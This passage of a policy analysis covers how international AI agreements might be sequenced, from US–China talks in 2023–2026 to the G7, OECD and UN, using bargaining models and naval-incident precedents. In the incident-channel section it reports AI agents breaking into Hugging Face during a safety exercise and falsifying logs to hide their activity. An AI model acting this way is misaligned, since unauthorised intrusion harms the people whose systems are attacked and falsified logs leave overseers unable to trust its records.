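# Sequencing international AI agreements: from US–China principles to the G7, the OECD and the UN

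## What sequencing means and why negotiators start small

In international negotiation, sequencing means choosing which states agree first, what they agree on, and when and how others join. Rules meant to apply worldwide need some such order because nearly two hundred governments rarely act at once. One proposed order for artificial intelligence (AI) starts with principles agreed between the United States and China. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, would take these up next, followed by the United Nations. In September 2026, the United States and China made a start of sorts by agreeing on a channel for contact about serious AI incidents and on further government talks.

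Rival proposals would begin with the democracies, include every state from the start, or rely on parallel national laws instead of an international agreement. Choosing among them requires understanding how the number and kind of parties affect a bargain, which political scientists have studied mostly in trade and the environment.

### From principles to a verified treaty

Commitments between states vary in how demanding they are. Principles are the least demanding. They are stated aims or limits that are not legally binding and usually come with no way to check compliance, and two leaders can issue them in an afternoon. Confidence-building measures are a little more demanding. They are modest practical steps, such as a hotline or an exchange of data, that lower the risk of rivals misreading each other, and each side soon learns whether the other follows through. A treaty is a written agreement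 that binds its parties under international law once it is in force. The most demanding treaties add verification, the means by which parties check that the others are complying.

An agreement deepens as it moves from principles toward a verified treaty, and it widens as it adds members. Either can come first. Two states might work up to a verified treaty before opening it to others, who would then join after the text was settled. Or they might spread weak principles around the world and strengthen them later, when each change would need the consent of many states.

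Published proposals for AI differ on how far the United States and China should go alone. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, a forum for semi-official diplomacy on AI, set out one plan in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, September 2026). He proposed starting with voluntary pledges between AI laboratories, with independent evaluation, and moving to binding rules and an international enforcement body. He called US–China cooperation an "obvious focus". *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) focuses more on the two governments. It proposes confidence-building measures to support existing declarations on military AI, then US and Chinese commitments that each side could verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Its model is the Joint Verification Experiment, a Cold War trial of methods for checking nuclear treaties.

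### Which states sit in which forum

| Forum | Members | US and China | What it can adopt | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China pair | 2 states | Both | Joint statements, practical arrangements, treaties | Statements do not; a treaty binds both once in force |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US; the EU also takes part | US only | Leaders' statements, principles, codes of conduct | No |
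| OECD | Nearly 40 states | US only | Recommendations and Decisions; members can also negotiate treaties there | Recommendations do not; Decisions bind members that do not abstain; treaties bind their parties |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | Leaders' declarations | No |
| UN | 193 states | Both, each with a Security Council veto | General Assembly resolutions, Security Council decisions, treaties open to all | Assembly resolutions generally do not; Council decisions do; treaties bind their parties |

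China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so moving a US–China agreement to those bodies would not simply add members to the original group. If the G7 endorsed a US–China text word for word, six more governments would have accepted it, but China would have no seat when the G7 came to interpret or revise it. The same would be true at the OECD, with some thirty further states. China could adhere to an OECD recommendation, since the organisation opens many of its instruments to non-members, but it would have had no vote on the text. The step from the pair to the G7 is therefore closer to a second negotiation, with only some of the same parties, than to an expansion of the first. Apart from the pair itself, the smallest forum in the table that includes both governments is the G20, which has no permanent secretariat and no power to bind anyone.

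### Why advocates begin with the United States and China

The main reason given for starting small is computing capacity. Training a frontier model (one of the most generally capable at the time) takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so a rule that covers most of those chips covers most of the laboratories able to break it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*, October 2026 summary). Together, the two countries have about 82 per cent. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

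Commentators still quote an older split, which Miailhe gave as 75 per cent for the United States and 15 for China. Those figures match Epoch AI's May 2025 estimate of a different quantity, the performance of large clusters of AI chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the computing power in the country.

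These figures support the case for starting with the United States and China less clearly than its advocates suggest, because the United States is so far ahead. The United States and its allies could cover most of the world's chips without China, which is the argument for starting with democracies. The case for including China from the start rests more on what it could do outside an agreement. Brundage and Werner observed in April 2025 that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones within months, and they argued that export controls were slowing China's progress but could not stop it. The imbalance in chips also affects what the two countries could agree on. A cap on the size of training runs would constrain American laboratories first, while a freeze on chip stocks would hold China at about a seventh of the American total.

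### Vetoes, breadth and depth

Bargaining theory gives a more general reason to start small. When an agreement must be unanimous, every party holds a veto. If each government had an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting a given text, two governments would both accept it 81 per cent of the time, seven about 48 per cent and twenty about 12 per cent. Real governments do not decide independently, because they copy one another and trade favours, but the odds still worsen as more governments join. It is also easier for two governments than for twenty to exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs or chip exports.

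Small deals become a burden if negotiators have to keep making them. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier compare a single multilateral agreement with a series of bilateral ones. A single agreement offers every state the same terms, however hard it will find compliance, and so wastes inducements on states that would have settled for less. Bilateral deals can fit each state, but they require many more negotiations. Five states make 10 pairs, and the 193 members of the UN make 18,528.

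The best-known argument for starting small concerns depth, meaning how far an agreement moves states from what they would have done anyway. Many scholars have thought that depth trades off against breadth, the number of members. The usual example is the European Community, which six states founded in the 1950s partly because other western European governments did not want to integrate so far, and including them would have weakened the founding treaty.

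Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) noted in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that multilateral organizations usually start with far fewer members than their designers eventually want, and argued that this can be a rational strategy. An organization that begins with its keenest members and admits others as they become willing should end up with deeper rules than one that begins with everybody. Gilligan set out a simplified version of the argument in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). Eleven states, ranked from most to least cooperative, vote by simple majority on one policy for all members. If all eleven are members, the sixth state's preference wins because it is the median. If only the five keenest are members, the median is the third state, and the rule is much stricter.

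### Five states and one rule

A smaller case shows the strategy's benefits and drawbacks. Five states, A to E, negotiate a limit on some dangerous activity. Strictness runs from 0 (no limit) to 10, and without an agreement every state stays at 0. Each state will accept a limit up to a certain strictness if the other members accept limits too: A up to 8, B up to 7, C up to 5, D up to 3 and E up to 2. Beyond that point, a state wants one unit of compensation for each extra step.

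If all five must agree on one rule, the rule is 2, because E will sign nothing higher. A and B can settle on 7 on their own, then invite the others to join on the same terms and compensate them for the difference. C asks for 2 units, D for 4 and E for 5, a total of 11.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | D | E | Sum | Weakest | Payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rule, all five must agree | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
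| A and B only | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B admit C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| They also admit D | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 6 |
| They also admit E | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 35 | 7 | 11 |
| A separate level for each state | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 25 | 2 | 0 |

Before it admits anyone, the pair's agreement has a total strictness of 14, compared with 10 for the five-state rule, but it leaves three states with no limit. Each newcomer then moves from 0 to 7. For each step, the founders have to give about 0.29 units to C, 0.57 to D or 0.71 to E, and they will stop when that exceeds what a step of another state's restraint is worth to them. The transfer could be access to chips instead of money. The founders could also penalize outsiders, since a trade sanction that takes 5 units from E moves it as far as a gift of 5.

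The order in which states join an agreement can change the rule they end up with, even if their preferences and the voting threshold stay the same. Suppose that changing the rule now takes two-thirds of the votes, the threshold in the model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. With five members, that means four votes. If all five start together at 0 and tighten the rule step by step, they stop at 3, where D and E both refuse to go further. If A and B start at 7 and the others join later, C, D and E may all want a looser rule, but they have only three votes, so the rule stays at 7.

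The newcomers still need a reason to join, either a payment or a change in their view of the danger. Waiting for their view to change requires no payment from the founders, but it takes time.

### Gilligan's reply

Gilligan traced the whole trade-off to the assumption that all members must hold the same level of policy. Many treaties do not require this. In the last row of the table, each state accepts the strictest limit it is willing to. Total strictness reaches 25 with every state included and no payments, well above the total under the unanimous rule and above the total for the pair alone. D's reluctance gives no other state a reason to do less, because D wants a loose limit for itself and gains nothing from loose limits on A and B.

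He goes further in his formal model, where the broader treaty is also the deeper one. Five states pollute a shared environment. One of them, picked at random, proposes a treaty that names its members and sets a pollution level for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round, and a proposer is again picked at random. Once a treaty exists, members punish a cheat by returning to their old pollution levels for a fixed period.

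In his numerical example, four of the states would each emit 1 unit if left alone and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five, proposed by one of the four, allows the proposer 0.51, the other three 0.11 each and the heavy polluter 1.34, for a total of about 2.18. If the treaty leaves out the heavy polluter, the total rises to about 3.47, because the heavy polluter emits its full 2 units and the other four emit 1.47 between them instead of 0.84. The four cut more when the heavy polluter takes part because its cuts benefit them all, and the proposer can use that gain to get deeper cuts from the others while still leaving them willing to sign.

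The example also shows a weakness, which Gilligan acknowledges. The heavy polluter does better outside the treaty, where it benefits from the others' cuts without making any itself. It signs only because the model gives every invited state a veto, so refusing would delay the treaty without letting the polluter free-ride. Real treaties usually enter into force without every state, which gives states a reason to stay out again.

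Whether Gilligan's reply holds for AI depends on the obligation. Negotiators can set some obligations at different levels for different states, such as a ceiling on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), a reporting threshold or a share of inspection costs. The old trade-off remains for bans, such as a promise never to let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, because a state cannot adopt a ban in part. Gilligan himself allowed for cases where a single policy is the whole point, as in a currency union. He also suggested that some states might unify their policy first to gain leverage in a later bargain with the rest, which is a reason to start small even if his argument is right.

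Adding up strictness across states suits pollution, where every tonne counts about the same, but it suits some AI risks badly. If somebody uses a model trained in E to design a pathogen, the limits that A and B have accepted will not contain it. For harms of that sort, the level that matters is the weakest state's. Separate levels for each state then do no better than the unanimous rule, since both leave E at 2, and the two-state agreement alone does worse than either. Only the five-state agreement with full payments raises the weakest state to 7. Where one lax country is enough to cause the harm, starting with two states makes sense only if they intend to pay the others to join later.

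Evidence from other fields is mixed. Gilligan notes that the founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 trade pact, invited states widely. They began with 23 members, about 60 per cent of market economies at the time, and soon admitted India, one of the world's most protectionist countries. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth appears in a group's first agreement, because larger groups want more varied things, but they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. If that pattern carried over to AI, it would favour a small founding group and fairly relaxed admission afterwards. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the dilemma too simple and probably misleading,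 because depth has several dimensions and the precision of an obligation is only one of them. The climate model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* allows a small first coalition to become a large one, and it contrasts narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that do not.

### What starting small costs

Whoever writes the first text gains an advantage. In Gilligan's model, even when all five states are identical, the proposer keeps about 0.49 of its pollution while each of the others keeps 0.25. Latecomers can see this advantage too, and they may refuse a rule they had no part in writing even when its content would suit them. Miailhe writes in The Korea Times that many middle powers would like to help write the rules they will live under, but lack enough chips to build their own frontier models. He suggests they pool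 budgets and expertise to gain some leverage. If Washington and Beijing present a finished text, middle powers can do little with that leverage except refuse to sign.

A state can also gain by refusing to join. The 5 units that E asked for in the worked example are the least it would accept, because it already benefits from the other four states' restraint without limiting itself. If each of those four values a step of E's strictness at a quarter of a unit, E's entry is worth 7 units to them together, so E can hold out for as much as 7. Developers who find a limit of 7 expensive also have a reason to train their models in a state with no limit, which weakens the agreement and gives the holdout a business to protect.

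How much this matters depends on whether members can keep the benefits to themselves. A government can set different tariffs for members and outsiders, but it can't reduce its pollution for members alone, and, as Gilligan points out, it has only one stockpile of biological weapons. Restraint in training dangerous models also benefits outsiders, whatever they do. Access to advanced chips, to the models themselves or to reports of serious incidents is more like a tariff, because members can withhold it from outsiders. Founders who want others to follow would need to offer some of that access.

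Early terms are also hard to change. In the example, the two-thirds threshold that stopped C, D and E from loosening the rule also stops A from tightening it, because nobody else wants an 8. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognises only the five nuclear-armed states of the 1960s. The danger is greater for AI because the quantities in a founding text can go out of date within a year or two. Brundage and Werner give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that outperformed several leading American systems with a fraction of their computing power. If two governments had set a threshold in training compute shortly before R1's release, a system that strong could have fallen below it, and every state they had admitted in the meantime would have had a vote on whether to lower the threshold.

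## The US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have so far not agreed on any threshold that could go out of date. Three years of talks have produced a decision to consult, one round of discussions that was never followed by a second, a named dialogue, a plan for an incident channel, and several statements that people should stay in control of AI, but no treaty. The incident channel would be the most practical result, but the two sides had not settled its details as of mid-November 2026.

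### The first attempt, 2023 and 2024

On 15 November 2023, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve safety. The meeting also restored high-level military contact, which China had cut in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A month before the meeting, the United States had tightened its controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

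Six months later, on 14 May 2024, delegations met in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which also included officials responsible for science, industry and the internet. The Americans raised the risks of AI and what they called China's misuse of it. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and said that the UN should be the main channel for global rules. The delegations issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

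Neither government has explained why the talks lapsed, but the Geneva agenda suggests part of the answer. The Americans treated chip controls as a national security matter separate from AI risk, while the Chinese saw them as the most important thing the United States was doing about AI. A meeting led by diplomats and White House staff was also better suited to exchanging positions than to sharing results from model tests. Biden and Xi did agree in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they announced this at a leaders' meeting rather than in the AI talks, and Donald Trump took office two months later.

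At Geneva, one side wanted to talk about chips and the other refused, so the talks did not benefit from one supposed advantage of a two-state bargain, the ability to trade concessions across subjects.

### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the leaders' agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". It also announces a return visit by Xi in the autumn and mutual support for the upcoming G20 summit in the United States and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in China. Trump and Xi could therefore expect to meet four times in eight months.

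Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. That describes a change of approach more than a commitment. The change in who ran the talks may have been more important. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, took them up with Vice Premier He Lifeng. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the two had met to set up a dialogue in which each government could notify the other of AI-related threats. Both men had more influence with their leaders than the heads of the Geneva delegations, and both were also negotiating over the trade dispute.

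### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent had spent part of the previous weekend working on the incident channel with Chinese officials. Before the summit, however, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he said China took the same position.

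Each government then published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quoted its passage on AI. A day later, Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which placed AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

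| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Choice of term | The leaders agreed to say SI instead of AI | No mention |

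The passages are similar enough to suggest a common draft. Both refer to the "next" exchange, as if one had already taken place, although Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as inaugural. Neither passage makes clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, a gap Berkowitz noted. The Chinese list also includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

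The only open disagreement was over what to call AI. Trump had announced on 22 September that his administration would call it "super intelligence", and after the talks he wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. AFP's *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reported that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied that Xi liked it. According to Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), China's foreign ministry said it respected the American choice and suggested that the parties seek consensus as the technology develops. The ministry has continued to use "artificial intelligence" in its own statements.

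The difference in names does little harm as long as "SI" is Washington's word for all AI, but it would matter in a binding text. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean systems that far surpass people at nearly everything, so a duty to report "SI incidents", read literally, could exclude the agents that are breaking into websites now.

A second disagreement, over whether the talks should lead to wider rules, attracted less attention but matters more for sequencing. On 28 September, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said that the UN should have a central role. Trump told the APEC meeting in November that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported. China therefore presents the talks as a step towards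 wider rules that the American president rejects, and the two governments have agreed to begin bilaterally without agreeing to involve other countries later.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the next talks, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. This was the most detailed agenda either government had given for the dialogue.

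Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account includes nothing about testing, the incident channel or a round of the dialogue.

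It is still not publicly known whether officials held the promised November round. They may have met quietly, or by video, as the two countries' new Board of Trade did on 13 November. But China's Commerce Ministry announced the Board's meeting within a week, and there has been no comparable announcement about the AI dialogue. It is also unclear who would have attended. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* places Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio beside Trump in Shenzhen, but their presence at a leaders' meeting does not show that they would have joined technical talks.

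Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), first published in The Epoch Times, reports no details from him about what they were. Trump had also said that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, as long as these did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". The most specific thing he could have meant by "joint guardrails" is an understanding Bessent described the same day, that humans should be involved in major military actions. The Chinese account of the meeting contains only the general phrase about human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. "Joint guardrails" is therefore best read as Trump's label for that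 understanding and for a wish to discuss regulation, and nobody has published a text.

The incident channel was not ready when the leaders met. Veja reported on 19 November that officials were due to settle its details in the following days. It may have opened since, but neither Bessent's comments after the trip nor the Chinese account gives a starting date.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In September each said he intended to attend the other's summit, and in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The plan could include AI, but neither Chinese list of results includes any AI business for Miami. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that the leaders might build trust first on something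 relatively easy, such as farm trade. If they do, they would take up AI later.

APEC, whose 21 members include both countries, also discussed AI. The chair of its senior officials said on 17 November that members had reached an important consensus on AI, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. He spoke in general terms about safe deployment and responsible use.

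### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel works only if companies tell their own governments what happened, the governments know which events are serious enough to pass on, someone is on duty at both ends, and each side trusts the other with the information. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, described most of these conditions to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

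An incident from July 2026 shows why the first condition matters. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dated the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the American government would have had nothing useful to tell Beijing for at least a week about what appeared to be an American cyberattack.

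A legal duty to report shortens the delay only if the deadline is short and the report reaches the right office. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day reports go to the state's emergency services office, which has no part in diplomacy with China. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules deal with damage to networks and data. It is less clear that they would cover a model that escaped its test environment without causing such damage.

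Experts disagree on the threshold. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that got into a Chinese university's server and copied nothing important would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The lower threshold would produce many more messages, some of them embarrassing, but the staff would get practice and each side would learn what the other's normal reports look like. With the higher threshold, the first message might come in the middle of a crisis, from people who had never used the channel.

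Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI. A government that receives a warning may be unable to tell which it is facing, because a government that had launched an attack could also claim that an agent had gone astray. The caller would need evidence, such as records of what the agent had been told to do. Even those records may mislead, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

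The people at each end need enough technical knowledge to judge such evidence. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Most calls could stay at that level, but Sisson said the two leaders should be brought in quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The staff would therefore need a rule for when to escalate a call, and regular test calls to make sure both ends understand it.

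Protecting sensitive data may be the hardest condition to meet. A useful warning would describe what the system did, how it got in and whether it was still running. But the system may have got in through a software flaw that the recipient could use against other targets, and describing what an unreleased model did would reveal what it can do. Triolo said that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected such information. A standard form could help if it listed the affected addresses and the steps needed to stop the attack but left out details of the model. The recipient would learn less about the cause but could still defend itself.

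### Incidents at sea, and unanswered telephones

The closest precedent for managing accidents between armed rivals is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, and their crews sometimes aimed guns or missiles in mock attacks. The American destroyer Walker scraped against two Soviet warships on successive days in May 1967. Washington proposed talks the following year, and the two sides signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

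The agreement sets rules of conduct. Ships must stay clear of each other's formations and may not simulate attacks by pointing weapons at the other side's vessels. They must use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together. Each navy gives several days' notice of dangerous exercises and reports collisions through the other's naval attaché, and officers from both sides meet every year to review incidents. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships. The agreement does not limit the number of ships or where they may sail. Serious incidents became less common, although better political relations in the 1970s probably helped too. The rules could not settle legal disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed over the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters.

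This record supports part of the case for an AI channel. Two rivals can make accidents less likely without first agreeing to stop competing, and the yearly meetings gave officers a reason to keep talking when relations between their governments were bad. But the September agreement contains only the reporting half of the naval model. A comparable AI agreement would also include rules of conduct, such as requiring developers to test cyber agents only on isolated networks, or requiring every agent to carry a signal identifying its operator. The navies also had two advantages that are missing with AI. They commanded the ships involved, whereas private companies run most advanced AI systems, and after a collision both crews knew whose ships had collided.

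The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement spread slowly, as other states copied it. Britain signed its own version with Moscow in 1986, and West Germany, France, Canada and Italy had done the same by the end of 1989. These bilateral agreements never merged into one treaty. A multilateral text that included the United States and China came only in April 2014, when 21 navies at a symposium in Qingdao adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The code sets out signals and safety procedures and discourages acts such as aiming weapons or fire-control radar at another ship. It is voluntary and applies to navies, not to the coast guards and fishing militias involved in many of the worst confrontations in the South China Sea. This timetable is discouraging for states that want to widen a US–China arrangement on AI, because the first British version took 14 years and a weaker text shared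 by many states took 42.

US–China military hotlines have a worse record. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach a senior official by phone. In 2008 the two countries agreed to set up a defence telephone link. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the American defence secretary asked for a call and the Chinese defence minister declined. China restored the dialogues only after the Woodside summit.

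Chinese officers have their own reasons for distrusting these hotlines. Many of the incidents occur close to China's coast, and in their view a hotline makes it safer for the United States to continue patrols that China wants it to stop. An officer who answers may also have no permission to say anything until party leaders decide what happened. The first objection applies less to AI, because AI incidents are not concentrated near one country's territory and those involving Chinese systems may call for a warning as often as those involving American ones. The second applies fully, because if party leaders must approve every message, the channel will be slowest when the incident is most serious. Routine communication about matters short of a crisis, with authority delegated in advance, would help more than another hotline.

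### What the talks should lead to

Both governments describe the dialogue as an exchange of views, and American analysts disagree about what should follow. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants the two countries to work on safety "in parallel", without binding deals. This arrangement needs no verification, because each country acts at home. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University expressed a similar view to VOA, saying he thought the realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system.

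Parallel work is useful against dangers that a country would want to reduce whatever its rival did, such as agents that escape from test environments. It helps much less when a laboratory skips a precaution because it fears that a foreign competitor will skip it too. Each government then needs some assurance about the other, and knowing how the other tests its models provides only a little of that assurance.

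Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, two technology policy analysts, would also confine the talks to technical exchange. They would bring in other countries through working contacts between regulators, without a summit or a treaty. The plan avoids much of the politics that stopped the Geneva talks, but it depends on having regulators to connect, and the United States has no federal agency with general authority over frontier models.

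Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants constraints on both sides but is among the more pessimistic about getting them. He said the limited results of September may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still saw value in dialogue as a confidence-building measure. These views are compatible if talks now prepare for a later bargain, but they leave open what would make that bargain possible. A cap on training would bind American laboratories first, and Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins".

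The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wants the two governments to discuss pacing, meaning how fast frontier development should go. This would address the reason laboratories give for skipping precautions, and it would require the most from both governments. Bessent has said that the United States "must stay ahead". For now, the two governments are unlikely to do more than explain why each cannot slow down alone, though even that could show which assurances each would need from the other.

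Neither government appears to have a body with both technical expertise and authority, which is an obstacle to every one of these plans. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models but cannot order a company to do anything. The Treasury leads the talks and has the president's attention, but testing models is not part of its role. In Beijing, the Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, the foreign ministry speaks for the dialogue, and universities and institutes with no power to regulate do much of the technical work on safety.

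The two governments could work around this by linking their technical bodies for routine exchanges and Bessent's office with He Lifeng's for decisions. Each government would still need a fast internal channel between its technical experts and its decision-makers. Otherwise the officials with the power to respond to an incident would have to wait for the experts to explain it.

### Chips and the talks

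Export controls have been part of these talks since Geneva, whether or not they were on the agenda. On 16 November 2026, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The administration also tightened scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. The rule's effect is hard to estimate because Epoch AI's figure for Chinese computing power leaves out rented capacity.

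According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the Commerce rule, the measure China objected to most that month. The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue. In principle this makes a trade easier, because Bessent can speak about both subjects, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt that the safety talks are about safety. Bessent did little to reassure them on 20 November when, in remarks that Frudd quotes, he blamed AI-based attacks on "the Chinese models", although the attack on Hugging Face had come from agents built with American models.

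China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still gave Trump a warm public welcome and kept AI as a subject for cooperation. In August 2022, by contrast, China closed military channels to punish Washington. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that divisions within the Trump administration were driving the latest curbs, which gave Beijing a reason to protect its relationship with the president. China's restraint may not outlast the politics behind it. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and the wider trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

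It is harder to say whether Washington should offer chips in return for Chinese commitments on safety. China has asked for chips, and relaxing the controls is one of the few concessions large enough to secure real constraints. But Chinese buyers would keep the hardware if the agreement failed, while a promise about safety can lapse overnight. The United States also already limits China's computing power without giving anything in return. The administration shows little sign of wanting to trade. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent on Trump's "very firm line", under which Nvidia's second-tier H200 remains the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence. Bessent added that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s. If demand stays low, an offer of more chips would give Washington less leverage.

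The export controls could also directly discourage reporting through the incident channel. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an agent running on smuggled chips, or on American chips that it rents in another country. An honest report would help the United States contain the agent, but it would also give American officials evidence for cutting off the company's supply of chips. The company and its government would both have a strong reason to keep quiet. An agreement not to use incident reports to enforce export controls would weaken that reason without requiring the United States to sell China any chips.

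## Human control of weapons: a two-country pledge and the UN votes

The United States and China have come closer to a shared rule on human control over weapons than on any other AI principle. Other governments have put versions of the principle to a vote at the UN, so it is an early test of whether a principle that two states accept will spread to the rest.

### Lima, November 2024

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. They also agreed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement. Press reports before the Woodside summit a year earlier had predicted a pledge covering autonomous drones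 as well as nuclear warheads, but the Lima statement set no limit on drones.

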